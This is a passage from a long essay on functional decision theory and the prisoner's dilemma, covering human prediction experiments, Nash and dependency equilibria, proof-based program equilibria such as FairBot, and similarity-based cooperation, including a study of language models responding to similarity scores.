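Many humans seem to be conditional cooperators. *Defectors Cannot Be Detected during “Small Talk” with Strangers* (Manson, Gervais and Kline, 2013) cites research indicating that they are the majority in social dilemmas. In the experiment reported in *The role of facial cues in signalling cooperativeness is limited and nuanced* (Lohse, Sanchez-Pages and Turiegano, 2024), players' expectations of their partner had a correlation of 0.61 with their own behaviour. Some of that correlation may be projection, but g could well be above one half, which leaves accuracy as the main question.

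The experiment by Manson and colleagues comes closest to Ana's situation. They put 105 students into groups of three same-sex strangers and let each group chat for ten minutes. The students learned only afterwards that they would play a one-shot prisoner's dilemma with each of the other two. A lone defector got $9, two cooperators $6 each, two defectors $3 each and a lone cooperator nothing. Each payoff is one less than in Ana's table, so the thresholds are the same.

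The students cooperated in 66% of their decisions. They correctly guessed their partners' choices toward them 109 times out of 206. Random guessing with the same proportion of "cooperate" guesses would have been right about 108 times. In 87% of cases, the guess matched the student's own choice toward that partner. Manson and colleagues suspect that the students, who guessed after choosing, based their guesses on their own choices.

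More than 90% of the students made the same choice toward both partners. If 66% of people cooperate and choose independently, two partners will make different choices about 45% of the time. Conditional cooperators who could tell cooperators from defectors would therefore have treated their two partners differently much more often than these students did.

People may misread even useful information. Manson and colleagues gave the students a questionnaire measuring callous and manipulative traits. After allowing for the guessers' own choices, they found that students expected *more* cooperation from partners who scored higher, perhaps because manipulative people can be charming in a ten-minute meeting.

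Other researchers have obtained better results. Manson and colleagues describe an experiment by Robert Frank and others in which three people who already knew what game they would play talked for half an hour, then predicted one another's choices better than chance. Jeannette Brosig found the same even after excluding players who had said they would defect. In Frank's experiment, however, players could promise to cooperate, so they were partly judging whether a promise was sincere, as the driver in the desert does.

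People are only slightly better than chance at that too. In *Accuracy of Deception Judgments*, Bond and DePaulo (2006) combined results from more than 24,000 judges, who told lies from truths 54% of the time. The judges believed 61% of true statements and 53% of lies. In Parfit's case, paying would still be worthwhile if the driver were this accurate, because the agent would expect to lose 390,610 by paying and 470,000 by refusing. In the prisoner's dilemma, Emil would be only 8 percentage points more likely to believe an honest promise from Ana than a false one.

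The percentage of correct guesses can overstate how well people predict cooperation. For *Better-than-chance prediction of cooperative behaviour from first and second impressions*, Schniter and Shields (2024) filmed 94 students just before they chose in a repeated dilemma, then asked 422 people around the world to guess what each student had done. Some of these raters saw a clip of two or three seconds, some a photograph, some only the student's sex and some only an identification number. They correctly identified 59.8% of the students who cooperated in the first round but only 44.8% of those who didn't. Because 74.5% of the students cooperated, about 56% of all guesses were right. A rater who always guessed "cooperate" would have been right 74.5% of the time without being able to tell the students apart.

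Ana needs to know how much more likely a human is to expect cooperation from someone who will cooperate than from someone who won't. If both choices are equally easy to predict, this difference is the 2a − 1 in the formula. In Schniter and Shields's experiment it is 0.598 − 0.552, or about 0.05. Lohse and colleagues showed photographs to 300 people, who knew that half the faces belonged to cooperators. Of their guesses, 50.8% were right, which was not significantly better than chance. The difference there is less than 0.02.

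For each study, the table gives the largest d that prediction of this quality could produce. d would be that large only if every human were a conditional cooperator.

| What people had to go on | Largest possible d |
|---|---|
| Talking to the player for ten minutes (Manson and colleagues) | 0.01 |
| Watching that conversation on video, unaware that a game would follow (Manson and colleagues) | 0.10 |
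| A photograph (Lohse and colleagues) | 0.02 |
| A clip, a photograph, the player's sex or only a number (Schniter and Shields) | 0.05 |
| A statement that might be a lie (Bond and DePaulo) | 0.08 |
| **Needed with Ana's payoffs** | **0.5** |

The highest figure comes from people who watched the conversations on video, and Manson and colleagues could not quite rule out that it was due to chance. Those viewers were also not playing the game themselves. Ana's opponent is like the students in the first row, who had to form their impressions while keeping up a conversation.

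### What the accuracy is based on

Even these small numbers may be too high for an FDT agent. Schniter and Shields found that 86% of the women and 61% of the men cooperated in the first round, and that raters expected women to cooperate more often. For those first-round choices, raters who saw a face did no better than raters who were told only the player's sex. If Emil expects Ana to cooperate because she is a woman, he would have expected it whatever her procedure output. His prediction is then like the one based on eye colour, which an FDT agent ignores however accurate it has been.

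Past behaviour is a more promising basis for prediction. The raters were more accurate when they guessed second-round choices after learning what had happened in the first round. Suppose Emil has heard that Ana cooperated with a stranger last week in a game just like this one. Yudkowsky and Soares hold that an FDT agent cannot imagine her decision function giving different outputs today and tomorrow on the same input. When Ana considers defecting against Emil, she must therefore suppose that she also defected last week and that he heard about it. But if her reputation comes from years of dealing fairly with colleagues who would otherwise have stopped working with her, then it was produced by a different procedure, or by the same one applied to a different problem. Her reputation would be the same even if she decided to defect against Emil, so a prediction based on it would not depend on that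 decision.

Many of us would be confident about which of our friends would cooperate in a dilemma like this, and much of that confidence comes from knowing their character and record. We could improve our guesses by asking them how they think about it, but our predictions depend more on character and record than on the decision a friend is still making. For d to exceed 0.5, Emil's expectation would have to track Ana's reasoning this time. He wouldn't need to simulate her brain, but he would need much more skill than people have shown at predicting strangers.

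### Poor predictors and people who look alike

A poor predictor can still give some agents a reason to cooperate, if they care about more than their own payoff. Suppose opponents can tell only that Ana overthinks things. A thousand overthinkers are each playing the game against a different person, and ten of them, including Ana, share her reasoning. If that reasoning leads them to cooperate, the proportion of overthinkers who cooperate rises by one percentage point. Suppose their opponents know this proportion, and each becomes one percentage point more likely to cooperate as a result.

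Each of the thousand then gains 0.06 points on average, or 60 points in all, while the ten who cooperate give up 30 between them. Ana's net loss is 2.94 points. If she is selfish, she should defect. If a point for any of the thousand matters as much to her as one of her own, she should cooperate, because the group gains 30 points overall. Because the opponents can't tell her from the other 999, the benefit of her cooperation remains but is spread across all thousand.

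The calculation assumes that opponents' expectations rise and fall with what overthinkers really do. People's beliefs about how often others cooperate can be quite inaccurate. Schniter and Shields's raters expected 54% of the students to cooperate in the first round, which was about 20 percentage points too low. Expectations that are too low could still change when overthinkers' behavior changes, but if they come from a fixed stereotype of overthinkers, the ten who cooperate give up their 30 points without any benefit to the thousand.

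## Checking the answer against Nash equilibrium

When FDT recommends defecting against a stranger, it agrees with standard game theory, where mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium of the prisoner's dilemma. They agree because both treat the stranger's choice as fixed.

### What a best response holds fixed

A player's best response is the choice with the highest expected payoff against a particular strategy of the other player. To find it, she holds the other's strategy fixed and varies only her own. In a Nash equilibrium, every player's strategy is a best response to the others'. Topper notes that a CDT agent likewise holds its opponent's action fixed while it considers its own.

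An FDT agent holds fixed only what does not depend on the output of her decision procedure. If the human's choice is independent of that output, she holds it fixed too, and FDT's calculation is the same as CDT's. So in any game against such a human, FDT recommends the best response to what she believes he will do.

The outcome need not be an equilibrium, because the human may not choose a best response. Against Clara, who cooperates by rule, Ana defects and gets 10 while Clara gets 1, although Clara could have got 4 by defecting. *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium* (Aumann and Brandenburger, 1995) shows that an equilibrium between two players is guaranteed if each knows the payoffs, knows that the other is rational, and knows what the other expects.

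The argument for defecting in a prisoner's dilemma requires much less. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, each player needs to know only their own payoffs, because defecting gives them a higher payoff whatever the other player does. Ana can therefore use this argument without knowing how a human thinks. To justify cooperating, she needs a reason to believe that the human's choice would vary with hers.

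### Whether shared rationality makes two players copies

One proposed reason is that both players are rational. Game theorists usually assume that rationality is *common knowledge*, which means that both players are rational, each knows that the other is, each knows that the other knows, and so on. According to Scientific American, this assumption is so widespread that game theorists rarely state it.

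The philosopher Lawrence Davis argued in 1977 and 1985 that under certain conditions the symmetry between the players makes cooperation rational, an argument that *Common Knowledge and Davis's Argument from Symmetry in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (1995) takes up. The essay *Rational Agents Cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma* presents a similar argument, much like Hofstadter's, which has these steps:

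1. Both players are rational, so each does whatever gets them the most of what they want.
2. The game is symmetric, so two rational players will make the same choice.
3. Both players know all of this about the game and about each other.
4. They therefore know that the only possible outcomes are mutual cooperation and mutual defection.
5. Both prefer mutual cooperation, so both cooperate.

If this worked, Ana would not have to find out how a particular person reasons, because any two rational people would be copies for the purposes of this game. Standard theory can encourage this view. *Modern and postmodern challenges to game theory* (2017) describes common knowledge of rationality as letting a theorist treat players as identical computers that run the same software on the same information and so reach the same conclusion.

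Commenters on the essay dispute several of the steps. One objects to the second step because rational agents can have different goals and use very different procedures. Their rationality limits what those procedures may output but does not make them the same. The game may also not be fully symmetric, since what Ana believes about the human can differ from what he believes about her.

The third step also assumes more than game theorists normally do. The essay's author takes complete information to include how the other player decides. The commenter replies that it covers only the rules, the available actions and the payoffs. Chess, for example, is a game of complete information even though players don't tell their opponents the reasoning behind their moves.

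The move from the fourth step to the fifth is a bigger problem, because mutual defection is as symmetric as mutual cooperation. Suppose rationality requires defection. Two rational players would then always choose alike, because both would defect. If Ana cooperated, she would be acting irrationally, and nothing in the first four steps implies that the human would do the same. He would still defect, and she would get 1. The argument shows at most that the two players *will* choose alike, but FDT requires that he *would have* chosen differently if she had.

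*Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* (2017) fills this gap with two stronger assumptions, "Necessary Rationality" and "Necessary Knowledge of Strategies". Under these, the players are rational and know each other's strategies in every possible world they consider, not only the actual one. It is then rational for both to cooperate. Even then, showing that defection is irrational does not establish that cooperation is rational, so the paper argues for that separately.

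Another comment on the essay compares the ordinary dilemma, in which no rule makes the players' moves match, with a modified one. In the modified game, both players submit their moves, and the organiser then picks one player at random and changes the other's move to match. Ana's move has a 50% chance of counting for both players, so cooperating raises her expected score by half the difference between 7 (mutual cooperation) and 4 (mutual defection), or 1.5 points. Even a CDT agent would therefore cooperate. The commenter objects to any definition of rationality that makes the ordinary game equivalent to this one, because it would define away much of the difficulty people face in coordinating.

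The essay's author does not apply the argument to ordinary people. In a reply to a comment, the author says that a rational agent will probably defect against a normal human because it lacks a good enough model of the human's mind, and so believes that its actions and the human's are largely uncorrelated.

### Common knowledge of which theory

Soares thinks that the standard assumption, common knowledge of rationality, already contains a decision theory. In the exchange that MIRI published, he says that it amounts, more or less, to "common knowledge that all parties are using CDT and this axiom". Two such players defect. If the axiom specified FDT instead, each would know that the other was running the same procedure, and both would cooperate.

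His anonymous correspondent, who identifies with mainstream game theory, doubts that FDT is a rival theory. The correspondent thinks people go wrong with accurate predictors because they describe the problem badly. FDT helps them describe it properly, by treating the agent as choosing between outputs of an algorithm, and the standard methods then give the right answer. The correspondent also denies that CDT represents mainstream game theory, which they think mostly does not consider such cases.

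Soares answers that the prisoner's dilemma is the clearest case in which FDT does more than organize game theorists' intuitions, because game theorists firmly believe that defecting is rational in a single round.

The two also disagree about what "best response" means. In their example, Death in Damascus, an agent can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and Death, who predicts perfectly, will be waiting in whichever city she chooses. The correspondent thinks this breaks the usual assumptions about rational players, because either Death will sometimes miss her, or she has false beliefs about what she will do, or she cannot choose the best response to her own beliefs. For instance, if she expects to stay, she expects Death in Damascus and would do better in Aleppo. Soares replies that fleeing is then the best response only by CDT's standard, which holds Death's location fixed. By FDT's standard,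 Death will be wherever she goes, so her best response is to stay and avoid the journey.

The same disagreement arises over copies in a prisoner's dilemma, where defecting is Ana's best response only if she treats her twin's move as fixed. Mutual cooperation is not a Nash equilibrium because either player would gain by defecting while the other cooperates, but neither copy can do this because copies make the same choice.

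The correspondent could accept all of this by describing the twin case as a different game, in which one decision sets both moves and the only possible payoffs are 7 and 4. FDT and game theory would then recommend the same action, and the only remaining dispute would be whether the game was still a prisoner's dilemma. That dispute doesn't arise with an independent human, because both theories hold the human's choice fixed.

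Work at MIRI on how players form beliefs about each other has so far relied on CDT, partly because nobody has a general method for calculating what would follow if a decision algorithm gave a different output. In matching pennies, one player wants two coins to match and the other wants them to differ, so each player's reasoning about the other can become circular. Soares describes a construction called a *reflective oracle*, which lets programs answer questions about one another without this circularity. In games that classical theory can represent, the stable beliefs always correspond to Nash equilibria. Because this work uses CDT, it does not establish which outcomes FDT players would reach.

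A typical human satisfies neither version of the axiom. He may defect without following CDT or cooperate without following FDT. *Modern and Postmodern Challenges to Game Theory* includes the objection that human reasoning "can be neither unique nor transparent". Ana therefore cannot infer his choice from a shared definition of rationality, and has to look for evidence that this particular person's choice depends on hers.

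### A human who expects the FDT agent to cooperate

Suppose Gil has read that FDT agents cooperate in prisoner's dilemmas, and he is 90% sure that Ana will cooperate. His expected payoff is 6.4 if he cooperates and 9.4 if he defects, so he defects. If Ana does cooperate, he gets 10 and she gets 1.

Mutual cooperation between Ana and Gil is unstable because Gil can defect while Ana cooperates. She does not share the reasoning that leads him to take advantage of her. Ben could not defect alone, because any reasoning that led him to defect would lead Ana to defect too.

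Once Ana knows how Gil thinks, she can tell that he will defect whatever her procedure outputs. She would get 1 by cooperating and 4 by defecting, so FDT recommends defecting, and Gil gets 4 instead of the 10 he hoped for. He would still defect if he knew this in advance. Neither can gain by changing only their own choice, so mutual defection is a Nash equilibrium. Gil was right that FDT agents cooperate with some opponents, but they don't cooperate with opponents who reason as he does.

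A nicer human can upset mutual cooperation too, although this time Ana is the one who abandons it. Hugo would feel so bad about exploiting a cooperator that being the lone defector is worth only 6 to him, not 10. His other payoffs are the same as Ana's. If he thinks that she will cooperate with probability q, his expected payoffs are:

- Cooperating: 7q + 1(1 − q) = 1 + 6q
- Defecting: 6q + 4(1 − q) = 4 + 2q

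Hugo therefore cooperates if q is above 0.75. He has read the same article as Gil, so he puts q at 0.9 and cooperates. But he would have trusted the article regardless of what Ana's procedure output, so his choice is independent of hers. She gets 7 by cooperating and 10 by defecting, so FDT recommends defecting, which leaves Hugo with 1.

If Hugo understood this, he would defect too, and both would get 4. The Stanford Encyclopedia calls a game like theirs a *common knowledge* prisoner's dilemma. Only Ana has a choice that is best whatever the other player does, and Hugo defects because he knows her payoffs and knows that she is rational. Ana being an FDT agent helps Hugo only if his expectation depends on her reasoning.

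Ana can make a similar mistake about herself. A commenter on *Rational Agents Cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma* warns that people who have just learned about FDT may decide to cooperate and then "get defected on". Someone who cannot model the other player in detail, including that player's model of her, may be closer to a rock with "cooperate" written on it, and a real FDT agent would defect against the rock.

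An FDT agent who recognises that she is among defectors does no worse than a CDT agent. Topper ran one version of his simulation with a large majority of CDT agents. While FDT agents were scarce, they defected like everyone else, and when he switched off random mutation, the ratio of CDT to FDT agents stayed at about nine to one. The FDT agents began to cooperate with each other only when the two groups were roughly equal in number.

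### Playing more than once

FDT often recommends cooperating with humans for the same reasons CDT does. The most familiar reason is that the players will meet again, so what Ana does today can cause the human to treat her better or worse tomorrow.

Suppose they play the running game repeatedly and the human follows a *grim trigger* strategy, under which he cooperates until Ana defects and then defects forever. The discount factor, δ, is how much a point in the next round is worth compared with a point now. It can also stand for the probability that there will be another round. Ana's total payoffs are:

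- Always cooperating: 7 + 7δ + 7δ² + … = 7/(1 − δ)
- Defecting from the start: 10 + 4δ + 4δ² + … = 10 + 4δ/(1 − δ)

Cooperating is at least as good as defecting when 7 ≥ 10(1 − δ) + 4δ, which simplifies to δ ≥ 0.5. If both players follow grim trigger and δ is at least 0.5, neither can gain by changing strategy alone, so cooperation is an equilibrium. The Stanford Encyclopedia credits John Nash with noticing this in his comments on Flood and Dresher's experiment. Conitzer's *AI Agents May Cooperate Better If They Don't Resemble Us* says the players need only be "somewhat patient", and its payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0 give the same threshold.

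The threshold for d in a single round was also 0.5, because in both cases Ana loses half as much by cooperating as she gains from the human's cooperation. In one round, d measures how much his cooperation depends on hers. In repeated play, his cooperation is certain to follow hers but comes a round later, and δ measures how much the delay reduces its value.

Permanent defection by both players is also an equilibrium of the repeated game, so Ana still needs some reason to expect cooperation, though not a strong one. Suppose δ is 0.9 and the human either follows grim trigger or always defects. Against grim trigger, cooperating earns her 70 and defecting earns her 46. Against a defector, cooperating in the first round loses her 3 points, after which she can defect as well. Cooperating at first is therefore better if the chance of grim trigger is above one in nine.

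If both players know which round is last, both have reason to defect in it, so neither can reward the other for cooperating in the round before, and the same argument applies to every earlier round. Game theorists call this *backward induction*. It relies on each player being certain that the other will reason this way, and in practice people usually cooperate until the last few rounds.

Suppose there are exactly ten rounds, and the human either always defects or plays *tit for tat*, which means cooperating first and then copying Ana's previous move. Against tit for tat, she gets 73 by cooperating nine times and defecting in the tenth round, compared with 46 by defecting throughout. Against a human who always defects, cooperating once to test them lowers her total by 3. She should cooperate in the first round if the chance that the human plays tit for tat is above one in ten.

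### Taking turns

Even in a single exchange, the human may be able to respond to what Ana does. David Hume described two farmers whose corn ripens on successive days. Each would gain from the other's help, but the farmer who helps first cannot count on help in return, so neither helps and both lose their harvests.

If Ana moves first, the human's choice can depend causally on hers, and the rule for d applies unchanged. She should cooperate if seeing her cooperate raises his probability of cooperating by more than 50 percentage points. In Shafir and Tversky's experiment the difference was 13 points, which would be far too small with Ana's payoffs, though she might know that a neighbour reciprocates much more reliably.

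If Ana moves second and the human has already helped her, CDT recommends giving nothing back. For an FDT agent the case resembles Parfit's hitchhiker, since the human may have helped only because he foresaw that she would return the favour. Suppose he helps with probability h if she would return the favour and k if she would not, and that she gives nothing to anyone who has not helped her. Returning favours earns her 4 + 3h on average, and not returning them earns her 4 + 6k. FDT recommends returning them if he is more than twice as likely to help someone who would return the favour as someone who would not. Here FDT could recommend cooperating with a human when CDT does not, but again only if he predicts her well.

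### Stag hunts and contracts

Some situations that look like prisoner's dilemmas have payoffs that make cooperation a best response. In a *stag hunt*, two hunters can catch a stag only if they work together, but either can catch a hare alone.

| | Other player hunts stag | Other player hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent hunts stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Agent hunts hare** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

It is a Nash equilibrium for both players to hunt stag, and also for both to hunt hare. If the human hunts stag with probability q, Ana's expected payoff is 4q if she joins him, compared with a guaranteed 3 if she hunts hare. She should cooperate if q is above 0.75.

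His choice does not have to depend on Ana's for her to have reason to hunt stag. Clara, who cooperates by rule, is an ideal partner in a stag hunt, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma her reliability is a reason to defect. The relevant q is the probability that he hunts stag if Ana does, so dependence can help by raising it. If he would hunt stag 60% of the time when her procedure outputs "hare" and 80% of the time when it outputs "stag", she should hunt stag, even though the difference, a d of 0.2, would be too low to justify cooperating in the running game.

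If Ana knows nothing about the human, she might treat his two choices as equally likely. She would then expect 2 from hunting stag and 3 from hunting hare, so the worse equilibrium is the safer one, which game theorists call *risk-dominant*. Letting one hunter go first removes the difficulty, because if Ana sets out after the stag, the human does best by joining her.

Many human dilemmas may be stag hunts rather than prisoner's dilemmas. If Ana felt as Hugo does about exploiting a cooperator, each would prefer mutual cooperation to being the lone defector, and each should cooperate if the other were more than 75% likely to cooperate. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports that critics such as Robert Sugden and Ken Binmore think a true prisoner's dilemma is a poor model of the problem of cooperation, because a problem has no solution if its cooperative outcome is not an equilibrium.

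An enforceable contract can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a game where cooperation is the best response. Suppose Ana and the human agree that anyone who defects pays a fine of 4 points. Defecting then gets her 6 instead of 10 against a cooperator and 0 instead of 4 against a defector, so cooperating is better by 1 point in both cases. Any fine above 3 points would work. If the contract takes effect only when both sign, Ana risks nothing by offering it.

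In the hitchhiker case, an FDT agent did not need to bind herself, but only because the driver could predict her. When the human cannot predict Ana, she needs the contract as much as a CDT agent does. The contract raises her payoff from 4 to 7, so it is worth up to 3 points to her.

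## Finding equilibria in which unlike players cooperate

A contract makes cooperation stable by changing the payoffs, but researchers have also found ways to do this without changing them. Some let each player learn something about how the other decides, and others drop the assumption that one player's choice stays fixed while the other's varies. None of these approaches requires the players to be copies, but each has another requirement that a human would have to meet.

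### Programs that read each other's code

Suppose Ana and her opponent each write a program to play the one-shot game, and each program receives the other's source code before it chooses. A *program equilibrium* is a Nash equilibrium of the game in which they choose programs, so neither can gain by submitting a different one. Even someone who follows CDT can submit a cooperative program, because her code causally affects what the other program does.

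The simplest cooperative program cooperates if the opponent's code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) calls it CliqueBot. If Ana and her opponent both submit it, each gets 7. If Ana submits anything else, her opponent's CliqueBot defects and she gets at most 4.

This cooperation is as fragile as cooperation under the strict reading of FDT. Critch (2016) points out in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* that adding a comment to one copy's code makes the two programs defect, even though the comment doesn't change how the code runs. A program could instead simulate its opponent and copy the result, but two such programs would simulate each other forever.

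FairBot avoids both problems. It searches for a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, cooperates if it finds one, and defects otherwise. The proofs use Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms about whole numbers that can also express facts about programs. If these axioms prove only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

Two FairBots cooperate when they meet, though this is not obvious. Each program's search seems to depend on the other's succeeding first, so one might expect both searches to fail and both programs to defect. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what the two would do, and all of them got it wrong at first.

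### How Löb's theorem leads to cooperation

The explanation is Löb's theorem. By this theorem, if a proof system proves "if P is provable, then P is true", it also proves P. So even a reliable proof system can't prove that conditional for every statement P.

The proof uses a self-referential sentence L that is equivalent to "if L is provable, then P". Suppose L is provable. The system can then also prove that L is provable, and combining this with L gives a proof of P. So if L is provable, P is provable. By assumption, the system proves "if P is provable, then P", so it can also prove "if L is provable, then P", which is equivalent to L. The system therefore proves L, and P follows.

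To apply this to two FairBots, let A be the statement that the first cooperates with the second, and B the statement that the second cooperates with the first.

1. The first FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof of B, so if B is provable, A is true. Likewise, if A is provable, B is true.
2. If A and B are both provable, then both are true.
3. Anyone who can prove "A and B" can prove each of them separately.
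4. So if "A and B" is provable, "A and B" is true.
5. Peano arithmetic can prove step 4 from the text of the two programs. By Löb's theorem, it therefore proves "A and B".

Both searches succeed, so both programs cooperate. The programs don't have to be the same. They can be written in different languages, and Barasz and colleagues show that they can even use different proof systems, provided that these have enough in common.

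The result does depend on what the programs do by default. FairBot defects unless it can prove that the other program will cooperate. If two programs instead cooperate unless they can prove that the other will defect, the same five steps, with "defects" in place of "cooperates", show that both defect and get 4 each.

FairBot cooperates with a program that always cooperates, and so gets 7 when it could have had 10. PrudentBot corrects this by requiring a second proof, that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. If someone could write Ana's earlier opponents out as code, Clara and Dev would fail this test, because they cooperate with anyone, while Ben and Emil would pass. The second proof uses a slightly stronger system, Peano arithmetic plus an axiom that Peano arithmetic is consistent. PrudentBot needs this axiom to rule out FairBot finding a faulty proof that a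 constant defector cooperates. With the axiom, PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and with other PrudentBots.

PrudentBot's test is only a rough substitute for checking whether the opponent's choice depends on PrudentBot's. A program that cooperates with everything except the constant defector would pass the test, although PrudentBot could defect against it and get 10. Barasz and colleagues looked for a sense in which one program of this type could be the best, but ran into several obstacles.

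Their programs are also idealised, since they can search through proofs of any length. Critch studied programs that stop after checking every proof of up to *k* characters. The ordinary form of Löb's theorem does not cover these programs, because the proof it guarantees might be longer than *k*, so he proved a version for proofs of limited length. Two FairBots cooperate if *k* is large enough, and otherwise run out of proofs to check and defect. The result also holds for programs with different limits, and for programs other than FairBot, as long as each cooperates whenever it finds a short enough proof that the other will.

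### An opponent whose code nobody can read

Critch calls access to each other's code "an extreme scenario for two humans". The table shows the payoff Ana would get from each program in the running example.

| Ana's program | Against an exact duplicate | Against a FairBot in another language | Against a program that always cooperates | Against Clara, whose code nobody can read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
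| CliqueBot | 7 | 4 | 10 | 10 |
| FairBot | 7 | 7 | 7 | 10 |
| PrudentBot | 7 | 7 | 10 | 10 |

All three programs defect against every human in the ordinary game, because humans have no code for CliqueBot to compare with its own or for the other two to prove anything about. FairBot takes advantage of Clara only because it has no code of hers to read. Emil cooperates if he expects cooperation, so the programs each get 4 against him if he predicts their defection.

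For FairBot to cooperate with a human, the human would have to provide a description of his decision-making exact enough to support a proof that he would cooperate. For Löb's theorem to apply, he would also have to examine FairBot's code and cooperate if he could prove that FairBot would. Two people could avoid these requirements by each writing a program and letting the programs play, but then the programs would be cooperating rather than the people.

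A looser FairBot might accept strong evidence instead of proof. It would have to judge people accurately, which people do badly with strangers. Löb's theorem would no longer guarantee that two such players could convince each other, because it relies on exact rules about what follows from a proof.

### Equilibria between dependent choices

The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn took another approach, in which the players read nothing and their beliefs do the work. Spohn (2007), in *Dependency Equilibria*, starts from a single probability distribution over pairs of acts, which may make one player's choice evidence about the other's. The distribution is a *dependency equilibrium* if every act that a player might perform has the highest expected payoff, given that the player performs it. For Ana, this means that

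Σ P(b | a) · u(a, b) ≥ Σ P(b | a′) · u(a′, b)

for every act *a* that she performs with positive probability and every alternative *a′*. Here *b* is the human's act, u is Ana's payoff, and each sum runs over the human's possible acts. The same must hold for him. If Ana never performs some act, the probabilities given that act are undefined, so Spohn approaches them through a series of distributions in which she performs it more and more rarely.

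This distribution is a dependency equilibrium for the running payoffs:

| | Human cooperates | Human defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Ana cooperates** | 0.375 | 0.125 |
| **Ana defects** | 0.125 | 0.375 |

Ana cooperates half the time. When she does, the human cooperates with probability 0.375/0.5 = 0.75, and when she defects he cooperates with probability 0.25. Her expected payoffs are:

- Cooperating: 0.75 × 7 + 0.25 × 1 = 5.5
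- Defecting: 0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 4 = 5.5

Neither act is better than the other, and the same is true for the human, so neither has a reason to change.

It is not a Nash equilibrium, because that would require Ana to treat the human's overall behaviour as fixed. He cooperates half the time, so she would expect 4 from cooperating and 7 from defecting. A mediator who drew a pair of acts from the table and privately told each player which one to perform would not help either. If the mediator told Ana to cooperate, she would know that the human had a 75% chance of having received the same instruction, and she could expect 8.5 by disobeying. Economists call a distribution a *correlated equilibrium* if no player can gain by disobeying such instructions, and the only one in a prisoner's dilemma is mutual defection.

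The difference between 0.75 and 0.25 is 0.5, the value of d at which Ana's two acts are equally good. In any dependency equilibrium where both players sometimes cooperate and sometimes defect, d must be exactly 0.5 for each of them. In the symmetric equilibria, if each player cooperates with probability x, each expects 4 + 3x. These equilibria range from the Nash equilibrium, where each player expects 4, to certain cooperation, where each expects 7. Certain cooperation is a dependency equilibrium if each player believes that the other would cooperate at most half the time if she herself defected. Kidambi, Neuhaus and Portakal (2025), in *Elliptic Curves in Game Theory*, proved that every game of this type has infinitely many dependency equilibria that are better for both players than the Nash equilibrium.

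Spohn had the idea 24 years before he published it, but put it aside because it "seemed to me of doubtful sense". When the players choose separately, the probabilities seem to make sense only if each choice influences the other. He answers that a common cause could link the choices. In a later manuscript, also called *Dependency Equilibria*, Spohn, Radzvilas and Rothfus give the example of the two prisoners in the original story, whose long criminal partnership may have shaped how both think.

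An FDT agent can accept this answer only for some common causes. Dependency equilibria use ordinary conditional probabilities, as EDT does. These probabilities may describe how one prisoner's choice would vary with the other's if the partnership taught both the same way of reasoning about such choices. But if it only made them both loyal, FDT recommends defecting. Spohn et al. suggest that players could come to see their choices as dependent by recording how often each pair of acts occurs, but such a record would mislead the generous and wary colleagues in the earlier example.

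Two people can also both wrongly believe that their choices depend on each other. If they cooperate because of this belief, the outcome looks like an equilibrium to both of them, although either could have got 10 by defecting. The equilibrium gives Ana a reason to cooperate only if the human's choice actually depends on hers.

### How much similarity is enough

*Similarity-Based Cooperative Equilibrium* (Oesterheld et al., 2022) again considers players who submit programs, but each program, or *policy*, receives only a number that measures how different the two policies are.

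In the main example, each policy receives a number and cooperates if that number is no higher than its threshold. Otherwise it defects. The number is the gap between the two players' thresholds plus random noise between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each policy. If both players choose a threshold of 1, the gap is zero and both always cooperate.

Suppose Ana tries to gain by lowering her threshold to 0.8. The gap is then 0.2, so her policy cooperates only when the noise is at most 0.6, which happens 60% of the time. Her opponent's policy cooperates 80% of the time. With the running payoffs, Ana saves 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 points by cooperating less and loses 0.2 × 6 = 1.2 points because her opponent also cooperates less. She gains nothing, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium. Lowering her threshold would hurt her if cooperation gave the other player more than 6 points, and benefit her if it gave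 less.

The main theorem covers all two-player games. An outcome can be an equilibrium under some measure of difference if and only if each player gets at least the lowest payoff the other player could force on them, which is 4 in the running game. A measure with only two values, in effect "similar" and "different", is enough, so the players need very little information about each other.

However, this information must depend on the policy Ana submits. If she submits a less cooperative one, the measured difference must rise, and her opponent must trust the measurement. In the threshold example, the cooperative equilibria also require the two thresholds to be equal, so the players are alike in the respect that matters, even if they can see this only imperfectly. A human would have to settle on a policy in advance and let someone measure it credibly. Discovering that he and Ana have the same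 sense of humour would not help, because that would still be true if she decided to defect.

Such equilibria can also be hard to reach. Oesterheld and colleagues trained pairs of neural networks on a more complicated version of the dilemma, with the two networks taking turns adapting to each other. The networks generally ended up defecting. When the researchers first trained them to do well against both copies of themselves and randomly generated opponents, 26 of 28 pairs settled into partial cooperation.

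Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own*, build similarity into the definition of equilibrium instead of using submitted policies. They assume that if one player switches strategy, a similar player makes the same switch with probability *b* and otherwise keeps its current strategy. When *b* is 0, this gives the Nash equilibrium, and when it is 1, the players behave as copies.

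With the running payoffs, a player who leaves mutual cooperation expects 4b + 10(1 − b) = 10 − 6b, which is less than the 7 from staying if *b* is above 0.5. A player who leaves mutual defection expects 7b + 1(1 − b) = 1 + 6b, which is more than the 4 from staying, again if *b* is above 0.5. The only equilibrium is therefore mutual cooperation when *b* is above 0.5 and mutual defection when it is below. Partial similarity is enough for cooperation, but only if *b* plays the same role as *d*. Kundu and colleagues acknowledge that a CDT agent who saw the similarity as mere correlation would still defect. An FDT agent who saw it that way would also defect.

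They also tested how nine language models respond to a stated similarity score. Six always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%, reaching full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%. Two of the models they tested further, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, responded to high scores even when told that the scores came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls. People can make a similar mistake, and Kundu and colleagues cite an experiment in which people were more helpful to strangers who supposedly shared their birthday. Like the matching color of the pink calculators, a shared birthday doesn't show an FDT agent that two decisions are linked.

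### Players who are partly visible

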